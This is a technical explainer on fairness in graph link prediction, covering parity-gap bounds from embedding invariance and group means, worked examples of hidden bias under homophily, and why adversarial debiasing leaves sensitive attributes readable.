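Madras and colleagues use the total variation distance $\varepsilon$ between the groups' embeddings to measure how much the embeddings reveal about the attribute. This distance is the largest difference between the groups' rates of "yes" that any yes-or-no test on a single embedding can produce. If the best test classifies 55% of women and 45% of men as women, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

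Their bound extends to pairs. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $v$ is fixed, the score is a function of one embedding, so its average differs between women and men by at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging over all women $v$ shows that the average scores of woman–woman and woman–man pairs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and averaging over all men $v$ shows the same for man–man and woman–man pairs. The dyadic parity gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

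When the groups are the same size, the bound on the gap drops to $\varepsilon^2$, because the difference between the groups is then multiplied in once for each endpoint. In the earlier example for mutual information, one cluster holds 80% of the women and the other holds 80% of the men, so $\varepsilon = 0.6$. A scorer that predicts a link whenever two people are in the same cluster links 68% of woman–woman pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), 68% of man–man pairs and 32% of woman–man pairs. The gap is 0.36, which equals 0.6². If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, no scorer could produce a gap above 0.01.

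These bounds also apply to thresholded scores, since a yes-or-no prediction is a score of 1 or 0. But $\varepsilon$ refers to the best possible adversary, not the one used in training.

### A bound that needs only the group means

Average link scores can be equal even when the embeddings are not invariant to the attribute. Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for scorers that use an inner product, it's enough for the two groups to have similar mean embeddings.

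They consider scores of the form $s(u,v) = z_u^\top \Sigma z_v$, where $\Sigma$ is a symmetric, positive-definite matrix. With the identity matrix this is the ordinary dot product. Let $p$ and $q$ be the mean embeddings of the two groups, $\delta$ the distance between them, and $Q$ the length of the longest embedding. The norm $\|\Sigma\|$ is the largest factor by which $\Sigma$ can stretch a vector, which is 1 for the dot product. Their Proposition 4.1 states that

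$$\Delta_{DP} \le Q\,\|\Sigma\|\,\delta.$$

The proof is short. Since the program draws the two nodes independently, the average score of a cross-group pair is $p^\top\Sigma q$. For the two kinds of same-group pair, the averages are $p^\top\Sigma p$ and $q^\top\Sigma q$. If the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ members, the first kind makes up a share $\alpha = n_0^2/(n_0^2+n_1^2)$ of all same-group pairs, and the second kind makes up $\beta = 1-\alpha$. (These counts include each node paired with itself, which hardly matters in a large network.) So

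$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|\alpha\, p^\top\Sigma p + \beta\, q^\top\Sigma q - p^\top\Sigma q\big| = \big|(p-q)^\top\Sigma\,(\alpha p - \beta q)\big|.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\delta\,\|\Sigma\|\,\|\alpha p - \beta q\|$. Neither mean is longer than the longest embedding, so $\|\alpha p - \beta q\|$ is at most $\alpha Q + \beta Q = Q$. This completes the proof.

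For example, suppose a network has twice as many women as men and links are scored by dot product. The women's mean embedding is (1.2, 0.5), the men's is (0.8, 0.5), and the longest embedding has length 2. Then $\delta = 0.4$, and by the proposition the gap is at most 0.8. The average score is 1.69 for two women, 0.89 for two men and 1.21 for a woman and a man. Pairs of women make up 80% of same-group pairs, so the same-group average is 1.53 and the actual gap is 1.53 − 1.21 = 0.32.

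If the groups were equally large, the same-group average would be 1.29 and the gap only 0.08. The formula above would then simplify to $\tfrac12 (p-q)^\top\Sigma(p-q)$. For the dot product, this is half the squared distance between the means, so halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter, and the gap is zero exactly when the means coincide. With groups of unequal size, matching means still guarantee a gap of zero, but the gap can also be zero when the means differ.

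*FairWire* (Kose and Shen, 2024) extends the proposition to any number of groups. Its bound replaces $\delta$ with the distance between each group's mean and the mean of all other nodes, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size.

A node-level adversary therefore does more than the proposition requires. Exact invariance makes the means equal, and with a leak of $\varepsilon$ they are within $2Q\varepsilon$ of each other. But the attribute can be completely readable even when the means are equal. For example, if women's embeddings all have length 1 and men's all have length 2, with directions spread evenly in both groups, a probe could read gender from the length without error. Yet both means are zero, and so is the average dot product for every pair type.

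### What averaging over neighbours does to the means

The distance between the group means changes with every layer of a graph neural network. Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 covers one round of averaging.

Start with the simple case in which every woman has the embedding $p$ and every man has $q$. If men make up a share $b$ of a woman's neighbours (counting herself as a neighbour), averaging moves her embedding a fraction $b$ of the way from $p$ to $q$. Let $b_W$ be the average of this share over all women, and $b_M$ the average share of women among men's neighbours. The difference between the means goes from $p-q$ to

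$$(1 - b_W - b_M)(p - q).$$

If no links connect the two groups, the difference between them does not change. It disappears if half of each node's neighbours belong to the other group. If all of each node's neighbours do, the groups swap positions and remain just as far apart.

So the effect of averaging depends on homophily. In Oklahoma97, 37% of friendships are between women and men. If every student had that mix of friends, one round of averaging would leave about 27% of the original difference between women and men. In the Pokec sample, where more than 95% of links stay within a region, about 90% of the difference between regions would remain.

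Real embeddings also vary within each group. Let $\tau$ be the largest amount by which any entry of an embedding differs from its group's mean, and $d$ the number of entries. The theorem's upper bound is

$$\delta_{\text{new}} \le c\,\delta + 2\sqrt{d}\,\tau,$$

where $c$ is an upper limit on the size of the factor $1 - b_W - b_M$. Li and colleagues compute this limit from the total weight of cross-group links, the largest number of neighbours and the share of each group that has any cross-group link. In their eight-node example, $b_W$ and $b_M$ are both about 0.22, so the simple formula predicts that a difference of 20 shrinks to 11.3. The actual result was 12.3, because the nodes in each group weren't identical. The theorem gives $c = 0.7$ and $\tau = 2$, and hence a bound of 18.

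The bound is often too loose to be useful for embeddings of realistic size. With 64 entries, the second term is 16 times $\tau$, which can easily exceed the original difference. Because of that term, the bound also does not rule out that averaging creates a difference between groups that started with equal means.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much of the difference remains after averaging, but this bound can fail. It uses the smaller absolute value of two limits on $1 - b_W - b_M$, although the factor itself may lie between them and be zero. For example, if everyone within a group has the same embedding and half of each node's neighbours belong to the other group, averaging removes the difference completely. Yet the bound is still positive if some nodes have more neighbours than others.

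After averaging, a layer applies a learned matrix, which can enlarge any remaining difference between the groups, so Li and colleagues' bound for a whole layer grows with the square of the matrix's norm. Training on homophilous links probably encourages this to some extent, because the group difference helps predict those links.

Kose and Shen derived a similar bound for several groups. The part that comes from the pattern of links is zero when there is no homophily, meaning that links fall within and between groups in the proportions expected from group sizes alone.

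### From raw scores to predicted probabilities

Proposition 4.1 concerns raw inner products, but link predictors usually pass these through a sigmoid, and experiments measure the gap in the resulting probabilities. Even when average raw scores are equal, the average probabilities can still differ. For example, raw scores of 0 and 4 have the same average as two scores of 2, but after the sigmoid the first pair averages 0.74 and the second 0.88.

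Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, gave the first bound for the probabilities themselves. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the root-mean-square distances of the two groups' embeddings from their own means. For two groups and a sigmoid,

$$\Delta_{DP} \le \tfrac14\, Q\,\|\Sigma\|\,\big(\delta + (1+2\alpha)\,r_0 + (1+2\beta)\,r_1\big).$$

For more than two groups, the bound has $2\delta$ in place of $\delta$ and includes a spread term for each group. Kariotakis and Konar conclude that bias has two sources, the distance between the group means and the spread within each group.

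Under exact invariance, the gap is zero however widely the embeddings spread, but the bound stays positive. The bound is therefore somewhat misleading about spread, which causes a gap only when the groups' distributions also differ, such as when one group is more spread out than the other.

The bound is also weak. If both groups have a spread of 0.5 in the earlier example with twice as many women as men, the bound is 1.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Embeddings have to spread out to distinguish people, so the bound will probably be uninformative for many useful models.

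Kariotakis and Konar's experiments are more encouraging than their bound. Their method, FairProp, builds on APPNP and uses no adversary. APPNP is a graph neural network that computes an initial embedding from each node's features, then repeatedly mixes it with the neighbours' embeddings. After each of ten rounds of mixing, FairProp adds the overall mean minus its group's mean to each embedding, which makes the group means exactly equal. The ICLR Blog Track commentary had suggested this kind of projection in 2022 as an alternative to Li and colleagues' method of reweighting edges.

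A single shift after the last round would also equalise the means, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount and move the smaller group further. If there were twice as many women as men, each man's embedding would move twice as far as each woman's. Kariotakis and Konar object that the minority would then bear most of the loss in accuracy. When the shift happens in every round, later rounds of mixing spread the correction through the graph, so the size of each node's correction depends on its position.

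They tested link prediction on three citation networks, with AUC now measuring how well the model ranks true links above non-links.

| Network | AUC, APPNP | AUC, FairProp | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Citeseer | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PubMed | 0.957 | 0.942 | 0.081 | 0.003 |

Making the means equal removed most of the gap in all three networks, even after the sigmoid, and reduced accuracy only slightly. When Kariotakis and Konar also penalised the spread within groups, the remaining gap fell to zero, but only when the penalty was strong enough to make AUC collapse. The "sensitive attribute" in these tests was whether a paper's topic had an odd or even number in the dataset, so it is not yet known how well the result applies to gender in a social network.

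### What the guarantees depend on

All of these results assume that the scorer takes only the embeddings as input. If a site also gives the scorer the number of friends two people have in common, that number can bring homophily back into the scores, even if the adversary has removed the attribute from every embedding.

The embeddings must also be invariant, exactly or to within a known $\varepsilon$, in the population that the site scores. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that only a representation that gives everyone the same vector can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Embeddings that are invariant across all members may therefore still vary with the attribute among members who log in every day.

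For links, the two nodes in a pair must also be drawn independently. A site that scores only friends of friends violates this even if every member appears equally often, because the choice of one person limits who the other can be. The two nodes in a true link aren't drawn independently either, so invariance gives no guarantee about the gap among true links.

Proposition 4.1 covers only average scores. Exact invariance also equalises how often each type of pair passes a threshold or ranks highly, but equal means don't guarantee this. The difference matters because members see only the top of a ranking. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that dyadic parity ignores where in the ranking links appear. In the example where women's embeddings have length 1 and men's have length 2, all pair types have the same average score, but every score above 2 belongs to a pair of men.

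## How can pairs stay biased when no single node reveals its group?

Masrour and colleagues called it naive to train a node-level adversary, which guesses each person's gender from that person's embedding, because the model may still favour same-group links in a homophilous network. They gave no proof or example, and their experiments didn't test the claim. They compared their method with four ordinary link predictors and corrected versions of those predictors, but not with a node-level adversary.

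Their networks were homophilous. In the class at the Dutch school, 54% of same-gender pairs were friends, compared with 17% of cross-gender pairs. In the Google+ network the figures were 6.1% and 3.2%, and in the Facebook network 5.3% and 4.7%. But homophily alone can't make the claim true, because exact invariance still guarantees fair links when the site draws pairs independently from all its members and the scorer uses only the embeddings. Bias has to enter some other way, perhaps because the site scores only certain pairs, the adversary missed some group information, or the scorer uses information beyond the embeddings.

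### Two schools

Suppose a site's members are the pupils of two schools, each with 50 boys and 50 girls. Each pupil's embedding is a single number, which is +1 for boys and −1 for girls in school A, and the reverse in school B. The link scorer rates a pair by multiplying the two pupils' numbers.

The 50 boys from A and the 50 girls from B have +1. The other hundred pupils have −1, and half of them are also boys. An adversary given only this number can't predict a pupil's gender better than chance, however powerful it is, so these embeddings are exactly invariant to gender.

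| Pair | Ordered pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same school, same gender | 10,000 | +1 |
| Same school, different gender | 10,000 | −1 |
| Different schools, same gender | 10,000 | −1 |
| Different schools, different gender | 10,000 | +1 |

Same-gender pairs have an average score of zero, and so do mixed pairs. The dyadic parity gap is therefore zero. (The table counts each pupil paired with themselves. Without those 200 pairs, which all score +1, the same-gender average would be −0.01.)

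If the site suggests only schoolmates, every pair with a positive score consists of two pupils of the same gender. A boy at school A would see his 49 male schoolmates and no girls. The gap is 2, the largest these scores allow. Between the schools the bias is equally large in the opposite direction, and the overall gap is zero only because the two cancel. If a share $w$ of the scored pairs are schoolmates, and both kinds of pair have the same mix of genders, the gap is $|4w-2|$, which is 1.6 at $w = 0.9$.

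The usual training loss does not penalize this arrangement. Suppose friendships form only within schools, mostly between pupils of the same gender, and boys start with +1 and girls with −1 in both schools. A node-level adversary could then guess gender perfectly. If the encoder flips every sign in school B, scores within that school stay the same because both factors change sign. Scores between the schools do change, but half of them are +1 before the flip and half are +1 after it. Because all of those pairs are non-links, the expected link loss stays the same, while the adversary can now guess gender no better than chance.

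This is probably the best case for Masrour and colleagues' claim. Homophily inside each school rewards the encoder for recording gender, and the adversary only stops it from recording gender the same way in every school. Training moves in small steps, so it is less clear whether it would reverse the sign for gender in some schools. But with many schools and random starting values, about half the schools would have the opposite sign from the beginning.

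A single homophily figure for the whole network wouldn't show any of this. Structural features other than homophily also matter, and Marey and colleagues found in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* that none of the methods they tested, including those designed for fairness, was robust to them.

An adversary that also received each pupil's school could tell boys from girls, since +1 means "boy" in A and "girl" in B. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* that most methods pursued fairness across the whole graph and ignored each node's neighbourhood, even though graph neural networks work on neighbourhoods.

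### When the embedding also names the school

The one-number embedding predicts links poorly because it gives a boy at school A the same score with girls at school B, whom he has never met, as with his friends. A better embedding would have a second coordinate for the school, say +1 for A and −1 for B. Boys would then be at (1, 1) in school A and (−1, −1) in school B, and girls would be at (−1, 1) in school A and (1, −1) in school B.

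A classifier can now predict gender perfectly by multiplying a child's two coordinates, which have the same sign for boys and opposite signs for girls. But a linear adversary, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, learns nothing about gender because both groups have the same mean, (0, 0).

*LEACE* (2023) defines an embedding as linearly guarding an attribute if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the embedding, for any non-negative convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that this holds exactly when the groups have equal mean embeddings, and notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover the attribute.

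A linear rule can still predict group better than chance when embeddings are linearly guarded, because the definition of guardedness concerns convex losses, not accuracy. In the school example, a line with three of the four corners on the correct side would classify 75% of pupils correctly. An adversary trained with the usual logarithmic loss wouldn't find that line, because it minimizes its loss by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. AUC can also differ from chance. If a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three women and 0 for three men, both groups have a mean of 0, but a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman two times in three.

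With the school coordinate, the dot product is 2 for schoolmates of the same gender, −2 for pupils of the same gender at different schools, and 0 for every mixed-gender pair. Same-gender and mixed-gender pairs still have equal average scores, as Li and colleagues' bound requires when the group means are equal. But if the model predicts a link whenever the score is above 1, it links half of all same-gender pairs and no mixed-gender pairs. The bias now appears even if the site doesn't restrict itself to schoolmates.

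Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees and scaling them to unit length makes the geometry simpler. Half of group 0 then lies at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while half of group 1 lies at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). The groups still have the same mean. Same-group pairs score 1 or −1 equally often, and cross-group pairs always score 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the model again links half of the same-group pairs and none of the cross-group pairs.

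Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't reveal the bias. The sigmoid maps 1 to 0.73 and −1 to 0.27, which average 0.5, and it also maps 0 to 0.5. A researcher who compared average probabilities would report a parity gap of zero, even though every link the model predicts is between nodes in the same group.

A nonlinear adversary would detect the group from these embeddings, because the group determines which coordinate is zero. The example is therefore an argument against using weak adversaries and relying on equal means, but not against invariance, which these embeddings lack.

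Hiding an attribute from linear classifiers also gives limited protection against later uses of the embedding. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) considers log-linear models, which choose among classes according to weighted sums of the coordinates. Under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class model can't leak the hidden attribute, but predictions with more classes can reveal it completely. In the school example, a log-linear classifier with one class for each of the four corners identifies the corner, which reveals gender because each corner contains only one.

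A recommender based on dot products has much the same form as a classifier with many classes. The recommender compares one member's embedding with every candidate's and shows the highest-scoring candidates, which for a boy at school A are the other boys at school A.

### Which pairs get a score

A perfect adversary would force the encoder to change the two-coordinate embedding so that it revealed nothing about gender. If the new embedding still identified the school, it would also have to reveal nothing about gender within each school, because knowing the school would add no information to the embedding. Suggestions limited to schoolmates would then be as safe as suggestions drawn from the whole site.

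The same reasoning applies to any candidate set that depends only on the embeddings, such as the members whose embeddings are closest to a given member's. Under exact invariance, two embeddings carry no information about either person's group, so selecting pairs by their embeddings can't favour one pair type. The problem in the one-number example arises because the site picks candidates by school and the embedding doesn't record the school.

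Invariance can prevent an embedding from recording the relevant community. If 80% of a site's engineers are men and 90% of its nurses are women, an embedding that identifies a member's profession also reveals a lot about gender, so an exactly invariant embedding cannot fully identify profession. If the site then uses job titles to choose candidates, the embedding may reveal gender among the engineers even though it doesn't across all members.

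Friends of friends are a candidate set of this risky kind, because the site picks them from the graph. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey and colleagues show how the overall gap can conceal differences at particular distances. If $d$ is the number of links on the shortest path between two people, their decomposition amounts to

$$\Delta_{DP} = \Big|\sum_{k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[s\,\mathbf{1}_{d=k}\mid a_u=a_v\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[s\,\mathbf{1}_{d=k}\mid a_u\neq a_v\big]\Big)\Big|.$$

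The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{d=k}$ is 1 for pairs at distance $k$ and 0 for all others. The terms can have opposite signs, so a bias toward same-group pairs two links apart can cancel a bias toward cross-group pairs farther apart, as the two schools cancelled each other.

Their experiments suggest that something similar may happen in real graphs. On a sample of 2,779 Pokec users, with region as the sensitive attribute, Graphair had a parity gap of 0.02 overall but 0.16 at two links. An ordinary graph neural network had gaps of 0.15 and 0.26. On an artificial graph with strongly separated groups, Graphair's gaps were 0.01 and 0.42.

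The gap at a given distance depends on who is nearby as well as on the scores. For each person, Marey and colleagues average the scores of everyone at that distance, but count a score as zero unless the other person belongs to a particular group. They then compare these averages between groups. A model that gave every pair 0.5 would still show a gap if the groups had different mixes of people at that distance. UGE, the method from *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021), ranked real links in the Pokec sample barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, yet its gap at two links was 0.12. A good part of Graphair's 0.16 may therefore reflect who is nearby.

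This disparity is still a problem for members, even if the scorer didn't cause it. Suppose 4% of same-gender pairs and 2% of cross-gender pairs are friends of friends, and the site suggests a random tenth of them. It then suggests 0.4% of all same-gender pairs and 0.2% of all cross-gender pairs. The parity gap is zero within the candidate set, but across all pairs, same-gender pairs are twice as likely to be suggested. Adversarial debiasing could not have helped, because the site didn't use an embedding.

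### Looking only at true links

The gap among true links raises a similar difficulty, since friends aren't random pairs. Suppose half the women and half the men on a site are cyclists, and the embedding records only whether someone cycles, so it is exactly invariant to gender. The model predicts a link whenever two people match. It therefore links half the pairs of every gender combination, and the parity gap is zero.

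But suppose 90% of same-gender friendships join people who match on cycling, while friendships between women and men mostly start at work and have nothing to do with cycling, so only 50% of those match. The model finds 90% of the true same-gender links and 50% of the true cross-gender links, a gap of 0.40. The embedding helps predict same-gender friendships but not cross-gender ones, and an adversary looking for gender can't detect that difference. Even an adversary that saw both people's embeddings would do no better than chance on random pairs.

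Attempts to reduce bias can also narrow one gap while widening the other. Marey and colleagues adjusted a graph neural network's scores for pairs two links apart in a network of political blogs, where the sensitive attribute is political leaning. The parity gap fell from 0.20 to 0.13, but the gap among true links rose from 0.09 to 0.40. Their adjustment wasn't adversarial, and it badly reduced accuracy, with AUC falling from 0.89 to 0.61. Still, the result is a reason not to use one gap as a substitute for the other.

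### Information that bypasses the embeddings

The bias may come from a part of the scorer other than the embeddings. *DeBayes*, for example, deliberately separates the two. Its scorer combines the embeddings with a prior, an initial probability of a link for each pair. During training, the prior includes how many neighbours each node has in every group, so it accounts for the homophily and the embeddings don't have to.

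In the political blog network, embeddings trained with a prior that ignores political leaning split into a liberal and a conservative cluster. With the group-aware prior, the embeddings don't need to separate, but predicting links with that prior would still favour blogs of the same leaning. *DeBayes*, by Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie, therefore predicts links with the prior that ignores leaning. The paper concludes that checking the embeddings isn't enough, since predictions can be unfair even when the embeddings are completely unbiased.

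A more common addition is the number of neighbours two people share. Suppose two large groups have $n$ people each, and links form independently with probability $p$ within a group and $q$ between groups. Two people then have about $n(p^2+q^2)$ common neighbours if they are in the same group and about $2npq$ if they are in different groups. The difference is $n(p-q)^2$.

In a class of 13 boys and 13 girls with the Dutch class's friendship rates, two pupils of the same gender would have 3.6 friends in common on average, and a boy and a girl would have 2.2. Because the difference is a square, it is positive even if most links join women and men. In a network of heterosexual dating contacts, for instance, two women can have dated the same man, but a woman and a man have no partners in common. A scorer that ranks pairs higher for having more common neighbours would therefore favour same-group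 pairs in either kind of network, whatever the adversary did to the embeddings.

Results on real networks are less consistent. Masrour and colleagues measured whether predicted links raised or lowered a network's modularity by gender, compared with the true network. In the Dutch class, the Jaccard score, which divides the number of common neighbours by the number of people who neighbour either pupil, raised modularity by 50%. Preferential attachment, which multiplies the two people's numbers of links and ignores who their neighbours are, lowered it by 44%. They suggest that people of the same gender tend to have similar neighbourhoods, so scores based on neighbourhoods reinforce homophily. This explanation fits the Dutch class but is incomplete, because on Google+ the Jaccard score lowered modularity by 9% and preferential attachment raised it to nearly four times its true value.

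Engineers have good reason to use common neighbours, because many graph neural networks can't recover them from two nodes' separate embeddings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Labeling Trick*, give an example with three nodes. Nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ occupy symmetric positions in the graph, so a graph neural network without node features gives them the same embedding. The model then has to give $(v_1, v_2)$ and $(v_1, v_3)$ the same score, even though $v_1$ shares a neighbour with $v_2$ but not with $v_3$.

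A labelling step can provably remove this limitation for a sufficiently expressive network. SEAL, a method that predates this proof, takes the part of the graph around the two nodes being paired and labels each node by its distances to them before the graph neural network computes embeddings. A person's embedding then depends on whom they are paired with, so an ordinary node-level adversary has no single $z_u$ to examine.

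Using common neighbours can make link prediction much more accurate. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (Shao, Käfer and colleagues, 2026) compared link predictors on standard benchmarks. In a network of scientific collaborations, a plain graph neural network ranked 46% of real links above the 50th-best non-link. Resource Allocation, an untrained formula based on common neighbours, reached 64%, and NCN, which combines common neighbours with learned embeddings, reached 65%. Common neighbours alone don't work well everywhere. In a network of drug interactions, where the cut-off was the 20th-best non-link, the formula reached only 6%, compared with 65% for the plain neural network and 82% for NCN. A company that cared about accuracy would therefore probably want to use both common neighbours and embeddings. An adversary that checks only the embeddings would then miss part of what determines the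 score.

### Do indistinguishable nodes make links unfair?

Mattos and colleagues give a different reason for their claim that fair node embeddings do not translate into fair link prediction. They attribute the problem to the limited expressive power of graph neural networks, the range of structures a network can tell apart.

The Weisfeiler–Lehman test is the usual benchmark for which nodes a graph neural network can tell apart. It first gives every node the same label, then repeatedly replaces each label with one that encodes the node's old label and its neighbours' labels. If two nodes' labels always match, a standard graph neural network can't tell them apart without node features.

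The appendix example in Mattos and colleagues' paper resembles the one from *Labeling Trick* but adds groups. Nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ belong to different groups but occupy symmetric positions relative to $v_1$. A standard network therefore represents $(v_1, v_2)$ and $(v_1, v_3)$ almost identically, although one pair is within a group and the other crosses groups. Mattos and colleagues conclude that the network fails to capture this demographic difference.

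That is true, but it's an odd example of unfairness, because if the two pairs have the same representation, they get the same score and the parity gap between them is zero. The network can't score them differently, so if same-group pairs scored too highly elsewhere in the graph, it couldn't compensate by raising $(v_1, v_3)$ and leaving $(v_1, v_2)$ alone. The example therefore shows a limit on correcting bias, not where the bias comes from. Mattos and colleagues' wording supports this narrower reading, since they say the limitation gets in the way of training objectives that distinguish between pair types.

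A more expressive network might not help here either. If a symmetry of the graph swaps $v_2$ and $v_3$ and leaves $v_1$ in place, the pairs $(v_1, v_2)$ and $(v_1, v_3)$ are structurally identical. Even an ideal method of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe would give them the same score, unless it also received the groups or other features. In the *Labeling Trick* example, by contrast, the pairs differ structurally, so a more expressive network could use the difference.

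Expressive power could still cause bias indirectly, through prediction errors. Shao and colleagues tested a graph with a central path and many interchangeable leaves. A standard network gave the interchangeable links an average score below 0.5, so it would tend to predict that they don't exist. If one group's links were more often in such positions, the model would miss more of that group's true links. This seems possible, but it is a guess, because Shao and colleagues' benchmarks have no sensitive attributes and Mattos and colleagues don't compare networks of different expressive power.

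The argument also depends on how often nodes are truly indistinguishable. Shao and colleagues measured the share of links that a standard graph neural network can't distinguish from at least one other link, then rescaled it in a way that raises intermediate values. The results ranged from 0.001 in a protein network to 0.505 in the collaboration network. Their calculation assumes that all nodes have identical features. In Mattos and colleagues' datasets, each node has between 13 and 573 features, so exact ties should be much rarer. The argument doesn't apply to Bose and Hamilton's lookup table or to DeepWalk, because both can give symmetric nodes different embeddings.

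The experiments don't settle the claim. Mattos and colleagues report parity gaps between 0.00 and 0.03 for three methods that produce fair node embeddings (Graphair, UGE and FairWalk). Gaps this small seem to count against the claim, but the coding error that Oldenburg and colleagues found in the released program makes them hard to interpret. In the original UGE paper, which compared pair types on a Pokec network, UGE had smaller parity gaps than the other methods tested for all three sensitive attributes. Its gaps among true links were also smaller, except for age. Fair embeddings can evidently make predicted links fairer in some settings. Mattos and colleagues' stronger objections are about rankings and don't depend on the argument about symmetric nodes.

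A more general version of their point doesn't depend on symmetry. Suppose a site's candidate set contains too few cross-gender pairs, or its scorer gives too much weight to common neighbours. To compensate, the scorer would need information about which pairs are cross-gender. Exactly invariant embeddings can't supply it, however expressive the network that produced them, so the scorer would need each person's gender from another source.

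## Why do trained adversaries leave the attribute readable?

Exact invariance requires an adversary that is always optimal for the current encoder. Real training falls short of this, which is easy to miss because the adversary's own accuracy can suggest that the attribute has been fully removed. The best-known demonstration uses text rather than graphs.

### An adversary at chance, a probe above it

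Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on harmless tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's vector for each tweet. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time.

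After 50 passes through the data, the race adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
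| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed only a small part of what a probe could recover, although the adversary ended near 50% in every case.

Overfitting, in which the encoder removes the attribute from the training tweets but fails on new ones, does not explain why the attribute stays readable. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested probes entirely on tweets from the training set, accuracy was still between 58% and 64%. On tweets that the race encoder had never seen, the probe did better than before, at 59.7%. That is a bad sign for a social network whose encoder computes embeddings for members who join after training.

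### How the adversary falls behind

An adversary's accuracy is measured against an encoder that has just been adjusted to defeat it. Suppose an encoder stores gender as +1 for women and −1 for men. The adversary learns that positive means "woman", so the encoder swaps the signs, and the adversary is then always wrong. When the adversary learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs back. Averaged over training, the adversary is right half the time, but a probe trained on any frozen version of the encoder would predict gender perfectly.

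Real training is rarely this extreme, but smaller cycles of the same kind would look like the curve that Elazar and Goldberg saw, where the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50%. They didn't establish that cycling was the cause, but they found that rare words played a role. The vectors for these words probably received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

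A stronger adversary helps only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For gender, the largest adversary cut the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, but for race on the emoji task, no larger adversary did better than the original. Training five adversaries together, each from a different random start, worked better for race and cut the probe's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the emoji task.

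In a harder version of the emoji task, race was correlated with the correct answer. This is closer to a homophilous network, where the attribute helps to predict links. The probe's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary and higher with every larger one, between 63.8% and 69.4%.

### What a finite weight buys

Even if the adversary kept up with the encoder, the encoder would still retain some information about the attribute if doing so improved the link predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

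With an optimal adversary, the encoder minimises the link loss plus $\lambda$ times the mutual information $I(z;a)$. Take two equal groups and let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between their embeddings. In the earlier example with two clusters, the mutual information is roughly $\varepsilon^2/2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose also that revealing this much lowers the link loss by $b\varepsilon$. The encoder then minimises

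$$-b\,\varepsilon + \lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2},$$

and the minimum is at $\varepsilon = b/\lambda$. If $b = 0.05$, a weight of 0.5 leaves a leak of 0.1, and a weight of 5 leaves 0.01. The leak shrinks as the weight grows but never disappears, because the first bit of leakage costs almost nothing. (If the gain also grew with the square of $\varepsilon$, a large enough finite weight would remove the leak completely.)

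In three tests of Bose and Hamilton's method on MovieLens, more gender information remained when the predicted ratings were more accurate. Without an adversary, the probes' AUC for gender was between 0.66 and 0.74, and the error of the predicted ratings was between 0.85 and 0.87. With adversarial training, Bose and Hamilton got an AUC of 0.511 and an error of 1.01. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, got 0.539 and 0.919. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, got 0.678 and 0.874. The comparison is rough because the three tests used different probes and training setups.

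Raising the adversary's weight can ruin link prediction and still leave the attribute readable. Liao and colleagues tested several weights with their method, GAL, which trains a graph neural network against an adversary. They used citation networks, with a paper's topic as the attribute to hide. On CiteSeer, doubling the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 lowered one encoder's AUC for predicting links from 0.867 to 0.500, which is chance, but an attacker's F1 score for the topic fell only from 0.785 to 0.652. With another encoder, the same weight also ruined link prediction, but it lowered the attacker's score to 0.168.

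The results are worse for region on Pokec, where nearly all friendships stay within a region. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* tests Bose and Hamilton's method on two samples from the site. With a graph neural network as the encoder, a probe identified the region of 82% of users before adversarial training and 72% after. With node2vec embeddings, the figures were 87% and 84%. Random embeddings gave about 50%. The adversary was a baseline for the paper's own method and so might have been implemented with less care, but the experiments did tune its weight.

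### What a probe can miss

The Pokec probe was linear, so a more flexible one might have found more information about region. A low score from a linear probe is much weaker evidence about whether the attribute remains in the embeddings than a high score, because a nonlinear classifier might still predict it.

Wu and colleagues also used a linear probe, although their adversary was a neural network with several layers. It is fairer to give the probe the same architecture as the adversary, as Bose and Hamilton did. Elazar and Goldberg's results show that training such a probe from scratch can be enough to reveal a leak. But if the attribute is encoded in a way too complicated for the adversary to detect, a probe with the same architecture may miss it too.

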